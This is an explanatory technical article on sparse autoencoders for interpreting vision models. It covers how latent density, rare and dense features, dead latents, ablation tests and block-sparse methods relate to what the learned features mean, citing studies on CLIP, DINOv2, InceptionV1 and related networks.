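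The other common remedy is to keep only the *k* largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. This method needs no penalty, because L0 can't exceed *k*. A drawback is that an image of a blank wall gets as many active latents as an image of a crowded street.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tried many combinations of *k* and the number of latents, and chose autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed more latents or a larger *k* to reach this standard, which fits the idea that later layers have more features to represent. However, the last two layers needed fewer latents.

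### Why rare features can go missing

The loss is an average over all the training inputs, so a latent that helps slightly on many inputs can reduce it more than one that helps a lot on a few. Suppose an autoencoder trained on whole images has room for one more latent and already has a general dog latent with a density of 0.118. It could split the dog latent into two, perhaps for long-haired and short-haired breeds, or add a latent for a feature with a density of 0.001 that it doesn't yet represent.

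Assume that every dog image has one unit of error left, and that every image with the rare feature does too.

| Use of the extra latent | Share of images | Error removed per image | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the dog latent | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.0024 |
| Represent the rare feature perfectly | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

Splitting the dog latent reduces total error more than twice as much as using the extra latent for the rare feature, even though the split removes only 2% of the error on each dog image. The autoencoder would use the latent for the rare feature only if the split removed less than about 0.85% of the error on each dog image.

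The result assumes equal error per image. If each image with the rare feature had three units of error, representing that feature would reduce the error by 0.003, and it would get the latent instead. Because errors are squared, a feature that is twice as strong leaves four times as much error when it is missing. A rare but strong feature can therefore get a latent before a more common but weaker one.

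A larger dictionary (the set of directions an autoencoder learns) can include both latents. This is consistent with results from Claude 3 Sonnet, where larger autoencoders had latents for rarer concepts.

### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five of the layers that researchers usually study in InceptionV1, including the one with the curve detectors. These detectors are neurons, and there are gaps between the angles they respond to most strongly. Gorton tested the autoencoders' latents on the same kind of drawn curves that earlier researchers had used to test the neurons. Some latents closely matched known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles in the gaps, which no single neuron detected well. The network therefore seems to represent curves at these angles as directions that involve several neurons.

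The autoencoder also split neuron 3b:359, which responds to curves at two very different angles, mainly into three latents, one for each angle and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double latent was an error and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the double latent's largest activation fell, while those of the two single-angle latents grew. This supports Gorton's suspicion but also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend on λ.

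Splitting a neuron should produce sparser features, since each single-angle latent responds to only one of the two curves. In another case, a neuron that detects boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary latent and one specific to fur. Gorton gives these as examples and doesn't measure how often such splits occur.

Gorton's oversampling of strongly activated positions also affects measured density. The chance of sampling a position was proportional to the size of its activations. Suppose a curve appears at 1% of positions, and the activation vectors there are five times as large as elsewhere. Its share of the sample would be

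(0.01 × 5) / (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1) = 4.8%

A perfect curve latent would then have a measured density of 4.8% instead of 1%. A researcher could recover the true density by weighting each sampled position by one divided by the size of its activations. Oversampling also makes the autoencoder more likely to learn the curve, since errors on curves count nearly five times as much in the average loss.

### Reading a density histogram

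A density histogram shows how many latents have each density. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, because densities can range from nearly 1 to less than one in a million. On this scale, −1 means a density of 10% and −3 means 0.1%.

In 2024, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on CLIP's class token, using ImageNet photographs, and measured how the latents fired across 524,288 images. Every latent fired at least once, and an average of 26 fired per image (the L0). But nearly all the latents fired very rarely, and usually weakly. A version with 16,384 latents gave very similar results.

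A bar's height in such a histogram doesn't show how much its latents contribute to total activity. The invented numbers below are also for 16,384 latents with an L0 of 26.

| Density | Number of latents | Contribution to L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 15,000 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 2% | 300 | 6.0 |
| 17.7% | 84 | 14.9 |

Latents that almost never fire make up 92% of the total but contribute less than 1% of L0. The 84 densest latents contribute more than half of L0, though their bar in a histogram would be barely visible.

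To see whether the nearly silent latents had a meaning, the researcher measured how mixed the class labels were among the images that activated each one. A standard measure is entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is each class's share. If all the images come from one class, the entropy is 0. If they are spread evenly over 16 classes, it is 4. The nearly silent latents had high entropy, and they seemed to fire on unrelated images. High entropy alone doesn't make a latent meaningless, however. The same autoencoder had latents for rain, taxidermy and things associated with Italy, all of which can appear in many classes.

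The encoder weights of the latents in the cluster pointed in almost the same direction, which was stronger evidence that the cluster was more like thousands of copies of one feature than thousands of different rare ones. Copies with similar biases also tend to fire together. One image activated 6,458 latents in the smaller autoencoder, or 39% of them. Cases like this are hard to see in L0, because one such image among 524,288 adds only about 0.012 to the average.

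The autoencoder may have had more latents than it needed for ImageNet, which is much less varied than the images CLIP learned from. Its reconstructions captured 86% of the variation in CLIP's activations. Surprisingly, replacing the activations with these reconstructions made CLIP slightly better at matching ImageNet photographs with their labels. This may be because much of the missing 14% was useful for other images on the internet but not for ImageNet.

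### Telling rare features from dead or meaningless latents

A latent with a low density may detect something rare, or it may have no clear meaning. A dead latent never fires at all.

| | Dead latent | Latent in the nearly silent cluster | Latent for a rare feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firings in a large sample | None | Few | Few |
| Images that activate it | None | Unrelated | Share a property |
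| Typical strength | Zero | Weak | Often strong |
| Encoder direction | Could be any | Close to many others | Usually distinct |

Whether a latent looks dead depends on the sample. If it never fires on *n* random images, we can be 95% confident only that its density is below about 3/*n*. This limit is about 0.0006% for 524,288 images and 0.3% for 1,000 images. Tigers appear in less than 0.3% of ImageNet images, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 30% chance of containing none, so even a perfect tiger latent could look dead.

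Because of the ReLU, a latent can die during training, meaning that its output is zero on every input. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so training doesn't adjust them. To revive dead latents, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* adds a second loss, which trains up to 256 of them at a time to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. This loss is given 1/32 the weight of the main reconstruction loss.

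The method needs a rule for when a latent counts as dead. If the rule is 100,000 inputs in a row without firing, a working latent that fires on average once per 100,000 inputs would have a 37% chance of counting as dead after any given run of that length. A revived latent also may not be meaningful, since it could learn to reconstruct noise. Testing it on new photographs of the property it seems to detect, along with near misses, is a better check than measuring its density.

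### Features at different depths of a vision transformer

In the same study, researchers hand-labelled about 6,600 visual latents, the largest such set described here. They labelled 200 from each layer of three vision transformers: an ordinary classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions. Their categories included lines, shapes, colours, textures, objects and backgrounds, with others for latents that were polysemantic or impossible to interpret. Some latents responded mainly to a position in the image.

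In all three networks, latents for simple properties such as colours and lines made up a larger share of early layers, while latents for objects and other high-level concepts made up a larger share of later ones. Each latent counts equally in these shares, however often it fires, so a few dense colour latents could fire more often in total than hundreds of sparse object latents.

The researchers compared latents with neurons by mixing examples of both and rating them without knowing which was which. A clear meaning scored 1, a possible meaning 0.5 and no meaning 0. Sixteen students with no expertise in the field also rated examples. Both groups found the latents easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some latents seemed to represent abstract properties such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

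Early latents often fired on only a few patches in an image, sometimes just one. A grid of whole images therefore gave little idea of what these latents detected, so the researchers also showed the patches that activated each latent most strongly.

One latent in the first layer detected L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner fell within one patch. If only a quarter of corners did, its hit rate could be no higher than 25%, and its density would be well below the occurrence rate of corners. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels could also change whether the latent fired. A convolutional filter that moves two pixels at a time is much less sensitive to alignment.

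Latents in later layers can combine simpler properties. To recognise a Granny Smith apple, the classifier first used latents for green, then latents for round shapes and round fruit. A latent in a later layer fired only on Granny Smiths and, like the tiger-stripe detector, depended on both colour and form. Granny Smith is a single ImageNet class, so an accurate latent for it should be active on only about 0.1% of images, far fewer than contain something green.

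Across the three networks, latents that fired more often also tended to fire more strongly. In the middle layers, they often formed two groups, one rare and weak, the other frequent and strong. Lim and colleagues saw similar clusters in CLIP. The researchers suggest that some features are consistently informative while others are useful only for certain images. But these autoencoders keep only the *k* strongest latents, so a latent with generally weak activations will be kept less often, which could explain part of the relationship.

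### Testing a feature by switching it off

Even if all the images that activate a latent show blue feathers, the network might not use the latent to identify birds. Stevens and colleagues tested this by changing a latent's activation and passing the altered vector to the rest of the network.

They first encoded the vector and recorded the reconstruction error, *x* − *x*′. They then changed the latent, decoded the result and added the error back. Without this last step, any change in the network's answer might come from the autoencoder's inaccuracy. If the latent is set to zero, the whole procedure simplifies to

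new vector = *x* − *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

so it removes exactly what that latent contributed.

Suppressing a "blue feathers" latent for a photograph of a blue jay changed the classifier's answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. A separate test used DINOv2 in a system that labels each part of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" latent there changed the labels of sand patches to "earth, ground" or "water", while the other patches hardly changed. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

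In the study of 6,600 latents, the vision transformer partly relied on graffiti to recognise freight cars, because the two often appear together in ImageNet. The researchers found similar misleading clues for six other classes and switched off a latent for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%, and the network became better at telling images of the class from images that contained only the misleading clue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

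However, switching off one latent often has little effect. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested eight latents from a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, that classified aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The latents seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear and fuselage windows, though none was perfectly specific. For each latent, Sharma used the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly.

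| Change | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Suppress the latent at one position | 0% |
| Suppress it at all 49 positions | 0% |
| Blur the patch | 1.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 22% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 4.5% |

The latents identified regions that mattered, but no single latent was decisive. Blurring a region removes everything in it, including features that other latents represent. An aircraft also has many identifying features, whereas blue plumage may be the main difference between two similar birds. Suppressing several related latents together would help show whether the evidence is spread across them.

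### Whether density predicts interpretability

The most direct evidence on whether rare latents are harder to interpret comes from MAIRA-2, a language model that also takes images and writes reports on chest X-rays. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. Their autoencoder had 16,384 latents and kept an average of 256 active per token, so each latent fired on 1.6% of tokens on average. Most of the tokens they analysed were text.

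Another language model, GPT-4o, described each latent after seeing text that activated it and text that didn't. It then used the description to predict whether the latent would fire on new examples. The researchers measured interpretability by the F1 score of these predictions. About 46% of latents scored below 0.5, which they treat as the level of random guessing, and only 1.8% scored above 0.75.

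How often a latent fired did not correlate with its interpretability score. One of the most interpretable latents, which represented a raised half of the diaphragm, fired on only 0.03% of tokens and scored 0.97. Another fired on 99.3% of tokens and scored 0.40.

The tests used equal numbers of active and inactive examples where possible. As with the tiger detector, the scores therefore probably overstate how well descriptions of rare latents would work on ordinary text. The active examples also came from the strongest fifth of each latent's activations, so a description could score well without covering the weaker ones. GPT-4o did not receive the X-rays, so it may have missed what visual latents represent.

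Bouzid and colleagues also tested whether adding latents' directions to the model's activations changed the reports as expected. Among 50 highly interpretable latents, those that fired more often tended to produce more of the intended change, with a rank correlation of 0.40, so a rare latent can be easy to describe but hard to use for changing the model's output. The researchers suggest that this is because the model represents frequent features better.

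### Different runs can find different features

A serious objection to autoencoders is that training one twice on the same activations can produce quite different latents. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured this by training each type of autoencoder four times from different random starting points. They matched the directions from two runs as closely as possible, then averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. The table gives results for DINOv2.

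| Method | Variation explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| SAE that keeps the top *k* | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF, an older method | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The researchers suggest that a stability near 0.5 roughly means that half the features reappear in a second run and half are new. But the average could also be 0.54 if every direction had moved by about 57 degrees. Nor can we tell from the average whether rare latents are less stable than common ones. They might be, because fewer training examples determine their directions.

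The archetypal SAE is a proposed solution in which each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, whereas an ordinary autoencoder can choose any direction. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, which keeps the directions close to the data. Using every vector would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues grouped more than 250 million of them into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster averages. The relaxed version in the table lets each direction differ slightly from its weighted average.

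One test of whether relaxed archetypal autoencoders also find more accurate features used collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each kind of object had its own latent. For DINOv2, the best latents of an ordinary top-*k* autoencoder indicated whether an object was present with 81% accuracy. That is only slightly better than always answering "absent", which would be right 80% of the time with 20 equally common objects. The relaxed archetypal version reached 94%.

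The clustering step might make rare features harder to find. With 250 million vectors and 32,000 clusters, the average cluster contains about 7,800 vectors. A feature with a density of 0.001% would appear in only 2,500 vectors, and these might end up in clusters made up mostly of vectors without the feature. Its direction would then be hard to build from the cluster averages. Stable results could therefore leave out the same rare features each time.

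### How the number of latents changes the features

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how many latents it has. For the same network and images, a small autoencoder might have a single dog latent with a density of 11.8%, while a large one might have 118 latents for different breeds, each with a density of 0.1%. The densities would add up to the same total. So the number of sparse features in a histogram partly reflects the number of latents. More latents don't always produce this split, though. In the 2024 experiment with CLIP's class token, the images that most strongly activated a dog latent often showed many breeds.

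Adding a specific latent can also change when a general one fires. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has latents for stripes, with direction (1, 0), for orange, with direction (0, 1), and for tiger coats, with direction (0.6, 0.8). A patch of tiger with activations (3, 4) has two exact descriptions:

| Latents used | Reconstruction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes at 3 and orange at 4 | (3, 4) | 7λ |
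| Tiger coat at 5 | (3, 4) | 5λ |

The sparsity penalty favours activating the tiger-coat latent alone. The stripe latent would then not fire on tigers, even though the network represents their stripes, so its density would be lower than in an autoencoder without a tiger-coat latent. Limiting the number of active latents has a similar effect, because using the tiger-coat latent requires one active latent instead of two.

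Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep general features intact. They reconstruct each vector several times, first with a small group of latents, then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. The first group has to reconstruct the vector reasonably well by itself, which encourages its latents to represent general, common features. Later latents can add rarer details.

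In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) compared this design with a standard autoencoder on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Both autoencoders had 16,384 latents and learned from ImageNet without labels. The researchers then looked for the latent that best matched each of the 150 classes in ADE20K, such as "person" and "toilet", and counted a class as covered if that latent had an average precision of at least 0.3.

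| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per patch | 64.1 | 6.5 |
| Average density | 0.39% | 0.04% |
| Variation left unexplained | 46% | 70% |
| Classes covered | 41.7% | 45.0% |

The Matryoshka autoencoder covered slightly more classes with a tenth as many active latents, although its reconstructions were much less accurate. Principal component analysis left only 35% of the variation unexplained but covered 7.9% of the classes, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recognisable features. More than half the classes had no good latent even in the Matryoshka autoencoder. Linear probes could help show whether DINOv3 lacks features for these classes or the autoencoder missed them.

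## Features that fire on a large share of inputs

Most latents in vision autoencoders fire rarely, and *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* reports this pattern for every type of token it compares. But a few latents fire on a large share of inputs, and some autoencoders activate hundreds of latents for a single patch. Very dense latents could be real features that are nearly always present, or faults of the autoencoder.

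### Hundreds of active latents per patch

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 active latents per patch in CLIP, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. But there are 49,152 CLIP latents, so each fires on only about 1% of patches on average, and at most 5,000 could fire on more than 10%.

They suggest four reasons for the gap. Images may contain more information than text, each patch may cover more content than a text token, the class token may need more latents than ordinary patches, or training methods designed for language models may work less well on images.

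To allow for the size of patches, they compare the number of tokens. CLIP handles about 50 per image and GPT-2 up to 1,024 per text, roughly 20 times as many, so dividing CLIP's 500 firings per patch by 20 gives 25. The totals for a whole input are similar, at about 25,000 firings for an image and 12,000 to 76,000 for a text of 1,024 tokens. But about 500 features still fire on each patch, and there is no obvious reason why a photograph should contain as much information as 1,024 tokens of text. A better test would be to train the same kind of autoencoder on networks that differ only in patch size. If large patches are the cause, L0 should fall as the patches shrink.

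The class token can't explain much of the gap, because it is only one token in 50, and autoencoders trained on image patches alone had an L0 of about 760 to 1,010 in 11 of the 12 layers. The class token does activate more latents in deeper layers, with its L0 rising from 40 after the first layer to 1,189 after the last in autoencoders trained on all tokens together.

The eleventh layer was the exception, with an L0 of only 89. The sparsity penalty there was more than 300 times as large as in any other layer. The autoencoder explained 72% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99% elsewhere. Even so, its reconstructions recovered almost 99% of the performance that CLIP loses when the layer's activations are set to zero. Much of the high L0 in the other layers therefore seems to come from weak penalties and very accurate reconstructions.

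Results for the class token also suggest that the training method affects how often features fire. The table compares autoencoders that use a penalty with ones that keep only the 64 strongest latents.

| Layer | L0 with a penalty | Variation explained | Variation explained with 64 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 935 | 82% | 90% |
| 6 | 507 | 94% | 93% |
| 9 | 623 | 76% | 87% |
| 12 | 386 | 65% | 84% |

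In all 12 layers, keeping 64 latents gave higher accuracy than the penalty or came within one percentage point of it, so this accuracy didn't require hundreds of active latents. However, Joseph and colleagues found latents with several unrelated meanings when they kept 64 or 128, and they suspect that a higher limit may be needed. L0 can be low because latents merge features, as well as because they describe features efficiently.

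It is harder to test whether images contain more information than text. A test would require applying the same method, at the same accuracy, to comparable vision and language models, and no one seems to have done this.

### Eight active latents in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied DINOv2 with far fewer active latents. Its archetypal autoencoder had 32,000 latents, which the researchers call concepts, and explained more than 88% of the variation in the activations with only eight of them active per token.

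The researchers chose the number eight before training, so it isn't a measurement of how many features DINOv2 uses. This choice fixes the average density at 0.025% and means that at most 80 concepts can fire on more than 10% of tokens. The researchers did measure how much of the variation eight concepts can explain.

This doesn't directly conflict with the 500 reported for CLIP. The two networks were trained differently, their autoencoders worked differently, and the CLIP autoencoders often had much higher accuracy targets. Small gains in accuracy can require many more latents. Suppose a token's features point at right angles to one another, and the strength of each is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth strongest is a tenth as strong as the first. Each feature's share of the variation is then proportional to 1/rank².

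| Features kept | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| 8 | 93% |
| 61 | 99% |
| 608 | 99.9% |

In this invented example, a token could have eight active latents or 608, depending on how accurate the reconstruction has to be.

The last few per cent of the variation may matter little for some tasks. *Structuring Sparsity* describes an experiment that rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely. Classification hardly suffered until the rounded activations captured less than about 80% of the variation, but depth estimation needed about 90%. But an autoencoder's errors could do more harm than rounding, because it may leave out the same rare feature every time.

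### Concepts that fire everywhere except on the object

Some DINOv2 concepts fire on almost everything in a photograph except the object. For a picture of a rabbit, such a concept might fire on the grass and sky but not on the rabbit. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts and found them among the three most important concepts for recognizing several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats.

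An ordinary background detector would produce a similar picture, so they tested what made the concepts fire. For each explanation, they ran 8,000 copies of a photograph through the network, with different random parts masked. They then calculated the importance of each pixel:

importance of a pixel = average activation over the masks that leave it visible

The concept fired around the object, but the object itself was the most important region, and removing it stopped the concept from firing. This is possible because attention carries information between patches.

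Spreading the evidence across the image may help with classification. The classifier in this study used the class token and the average of all the patches, so evidence on a background patch counted as much as evidence on the rabbit. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence out also makes the network more reliable when part of the object is hidden.

"Elsewhere" concepts can cover most of an image and still be sparse across the dataset. Suppose rabbits appear in 0.1% of images and fill 30% of the patches in those images. A perfect rabbit detector would fire on 0.03% of patches, and a rabbit "Elsewhere" concept on up to 0.07%. Both would fire on the same 0.1% of images.

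They are also easy to mislabel. Someone who looked only at where the concept fires might call it "grass" and then count most of the grass in the dataset as missed cases. They could catch the mistake by checking photographs of grass without rabbits.

### Position detectors

A feature that records a patch's location is a clearer example of a dense feature. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) explains that attention ignores the order of its inputs, so a vision transformer has information about a patch's location only because the network adds it. Every patch in every image has a location, so this information is always present.

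*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found latents that detect position. In early layers, these latents tend to fire on a particular row, column or patch. In deeper layers, they fire on broader, less distinct areas, probably because attention mixes information from different positions. Together, the latents cover the whole image.

The next table gives the densities of three perfect position detectors in a grid of 14 by 14 patches.

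| Detector | Density by patch | Density by image |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 0.5% | 100% |
| One row | 7.1% | 100% |
| Left half | 50% | 100% |

All three features fire on every image, but only the last fires on a large share of patches. A perfect detector for the left half of the image also has the same density on any collection of images, because the share of patches in the left half never changes, whereas a dog detector's density depends on how many patches show dogs.

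Latents in later layers can use this position information. For example, one latent in the fourth layer fires on the left side of an object. It depends partly on a broad position detector in the second layer, which combines sharper position detectors from the first.

Position detectors can be hard to distinguish from detectors for things that usually appear in the same place. A latent that fires mostly near the top of photographs might detect sky. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* describes one way to check, which is to shuffle the contents of the patches while leaving the positional information in place. A detector for the top of the image should still fire there, while a sky detector should fire wherever the sky patches end up.

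Fel and colleagues found three position concepts in DINOv2, for the left, right and bottom of the image, that were much denser than the other concepts. These three fired throughout the dataset, though fairly weakly. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to identify a patch's exact location from its activations. The classifiers were almost perfect in the early layers, but their accuracy fell sharply after layer 8. By the final layers, the positional information had shrunk to roughly two dimensions, enough to give a patch's approximate horizontal and vertical position. This fits a change from many narrow position detectors to a few broad ones.

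Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv2's representation is partly dense. Their more direct evidence is the three position concepts. They also cite the directions of the 32,000 concepts, which are more closely aligned with one another than random directions would be. But closely aligned directions don't have to be active often, and part of the alignment may come from the archetypal method, which keeps the directions close to the data.

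### Whether dense latents are faults of the autoencoder

Researchers first debated this question for language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the densest latents in several autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small. The two densest were always the same. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in a text, and the other fired on about 35%, more strongly near the beginning. Both seemed likely to fire even more often without the limit on active latents.

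The same paper found pairs of dense latents with nearly opposite directions. The less dense latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. The paper suggests that these pairs result from a training failure in which one latent cancels out the other's mistaken activations.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that dense latents often reflect something real in the network. They define a dense latent as one active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether training produces these latents regardless of the activations, they used a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google:

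1. They trained an autoencoder and identified its dense latents.
2. They removed the directions of those latents from the model's activations.
3. They trained a new autoencoder on what remained.
4. For comparison, they repeated the process after removing the directions of an equal number of latents that weren't dense.

The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents than the comparison autoencoder, which still had many. If dense latents were only a side effect of training, the two should have had similar numbers. The difference held for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

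Sun and colleagues also offer a different explanation for opposite pairs. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If horizontal position runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, one latent can represent the left half and another the right. Each fires on half the patches, but together they describe one property that is always present. AlexNet has pairs of opposite edge filters for the same reason.

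They measured how close each latent is to being the opposite of another by multiplying two cosine similarities, one between the encoder weights and one between the decoder directions. If both are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Fel and colleagues also found opposite pairs in DINOv2, such as white and black shirts, but these concepts may not all be dense.

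The removal test shows that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but not that each latent represents one meaningful feature. A latent that responded to many unrelated rare features could also count as dense, and removing its direction would probably make it disappear too. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some dense latents may be such mixtures.

Fewer than half of the dense latents have an identified meaning. Some track a token's position in a sentence, paragraph or whole text, and others help to control how certain the language model is about the next word. In one late layer, about a fifth of the dense latents (21 of them) promote or suppress words beginning with a particular letter. Tracking position has an obvious equivalent in an image classifier, but many of the other roles don't.

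No one seems to have repeated the removal test on a vision model. A first attempt could remove the directions for left, right and bottom from DINOv2's activations and train new autoencoders on the result. Ideally, these would have different limits on the number of active latents, because a limit of eight leaves little room for dense ones. The test would also be useful for the CLIP autoencoders with hundreds of active latents, where it isn't clear how many latents are dense.

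### Dense latents as pieces of a larger feature

Some dense latents may be parts of a feature that needs more than one dimension, such as the angle of a curve. If angles form a circle in activation space, no single direction can represent them all.

An autoencoder can describe such a circle in different ways. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, names two of them: shattering, in which many latents each cover a small part of the shape, and compact capture, in which a few latents act as coordinates for the whole shape. Suppose curves appear at 2% of positions and every angle is equally common.

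| Description | Latents | Density of each | Active latents per curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slices of 10 degrees | 36 | 0.06% | 1 |
| Up, down, left and right | 4 | 1% | 2 |

Both rows describe the same network, but the latents in the second row are 18 times as dense. If the property were always present, as position is, each of these latents would fire on half of all inputs. Goodfire reports an intermediate case in real networks, where latents cover regions of different sizes and partly overlap, though its examples come from a language model.

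Block-sparse methods try to keep the pieces together. They divide the latents into small groups, or blocks, and limit how many blocks can be active, without limiting the latents inside an active block. One version keeps the blocks with the greatest overall strength:

strength = √(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + … + *z*ᵦ²)

Each *z* is the activation of one latent in the block and can be negative. Blocks with activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have a strength of 5. The strength measures how strongly the feature is present, and the individual activations indicate which version, such as a curve at a particular angle.

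*Structuring Sparsity* first tested three such methods on artificial data made by adding together points from circles, spheres and other known shapes. The best-matching blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. This shows the methods work when features have several dimensions, but only on data built to have that structure.

Real activations don't come with a list of correct shapes, so the methods were compared by how many bits each needed to describe DINOv3's activations. Grouping latents into blocks gave shorter descriptions than an ordinary autoencoder, and blocks of two to four latents were usually best. Part of the saving comes from naming blocks instead of separate latents. Choosing 2 blocks out of 10 allows 45 combinations and takes about 5.5 bits. If each block contains two latents, choosing 4 latents out of 20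 separately allows 4,845 combinations and takes about 12.2 bits. The full comparison also counts the bits for the activations, the remaining error and the dictionary.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, the average block used about three dimensions, even when it had room for 16. Fel, Kowal and Byun take this as evidence that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. However, a block could also use three dimensions because it combines three unrelated features. The examples they show look coherent, such as a block whose values change smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top, but they were selected, so they can't show how common such mixtures are.

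InceptionV1's curve detectors are a better test because researchers already understand them well. One block was active for curves at every angle, while each neuron or ordinary latent covered only a narrow range of angles. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the block as the angle changed. The largest repeats every 360 degrees, the second every 180 and the third every 120. The second pattern could explain why some curve neurons respond equally to curves facing opposite directions.

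Dense features stay dense when latents are grouped into blocks. The curve block fires on every curve, so it is denser than a latent for one narrow range of angles, and a block for position would still be active on every patch. But the position block would count as one dense feature with several dimensions, whereas an ordinary autoencoder might have several dense latents that are hard to interpret separately.

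This explanation is plausible for some dense latents but not yet established. *Structuring Sparsity* gives dense features as one reason for rethinking ordinary autoencoders, but its main tests concern the shapes of features and how compactly blocks describe them. Fel, Kowal and Byun also doubt that block sparsity will suit every kind of network. A more direct test would train an ordinary autoencoder and a block-sparse one on the same activations, then check whether the dense latents of the first fall within a few blocks of the second. Those blocks would then need testing on new images to check that each represents one property and not a mixture.
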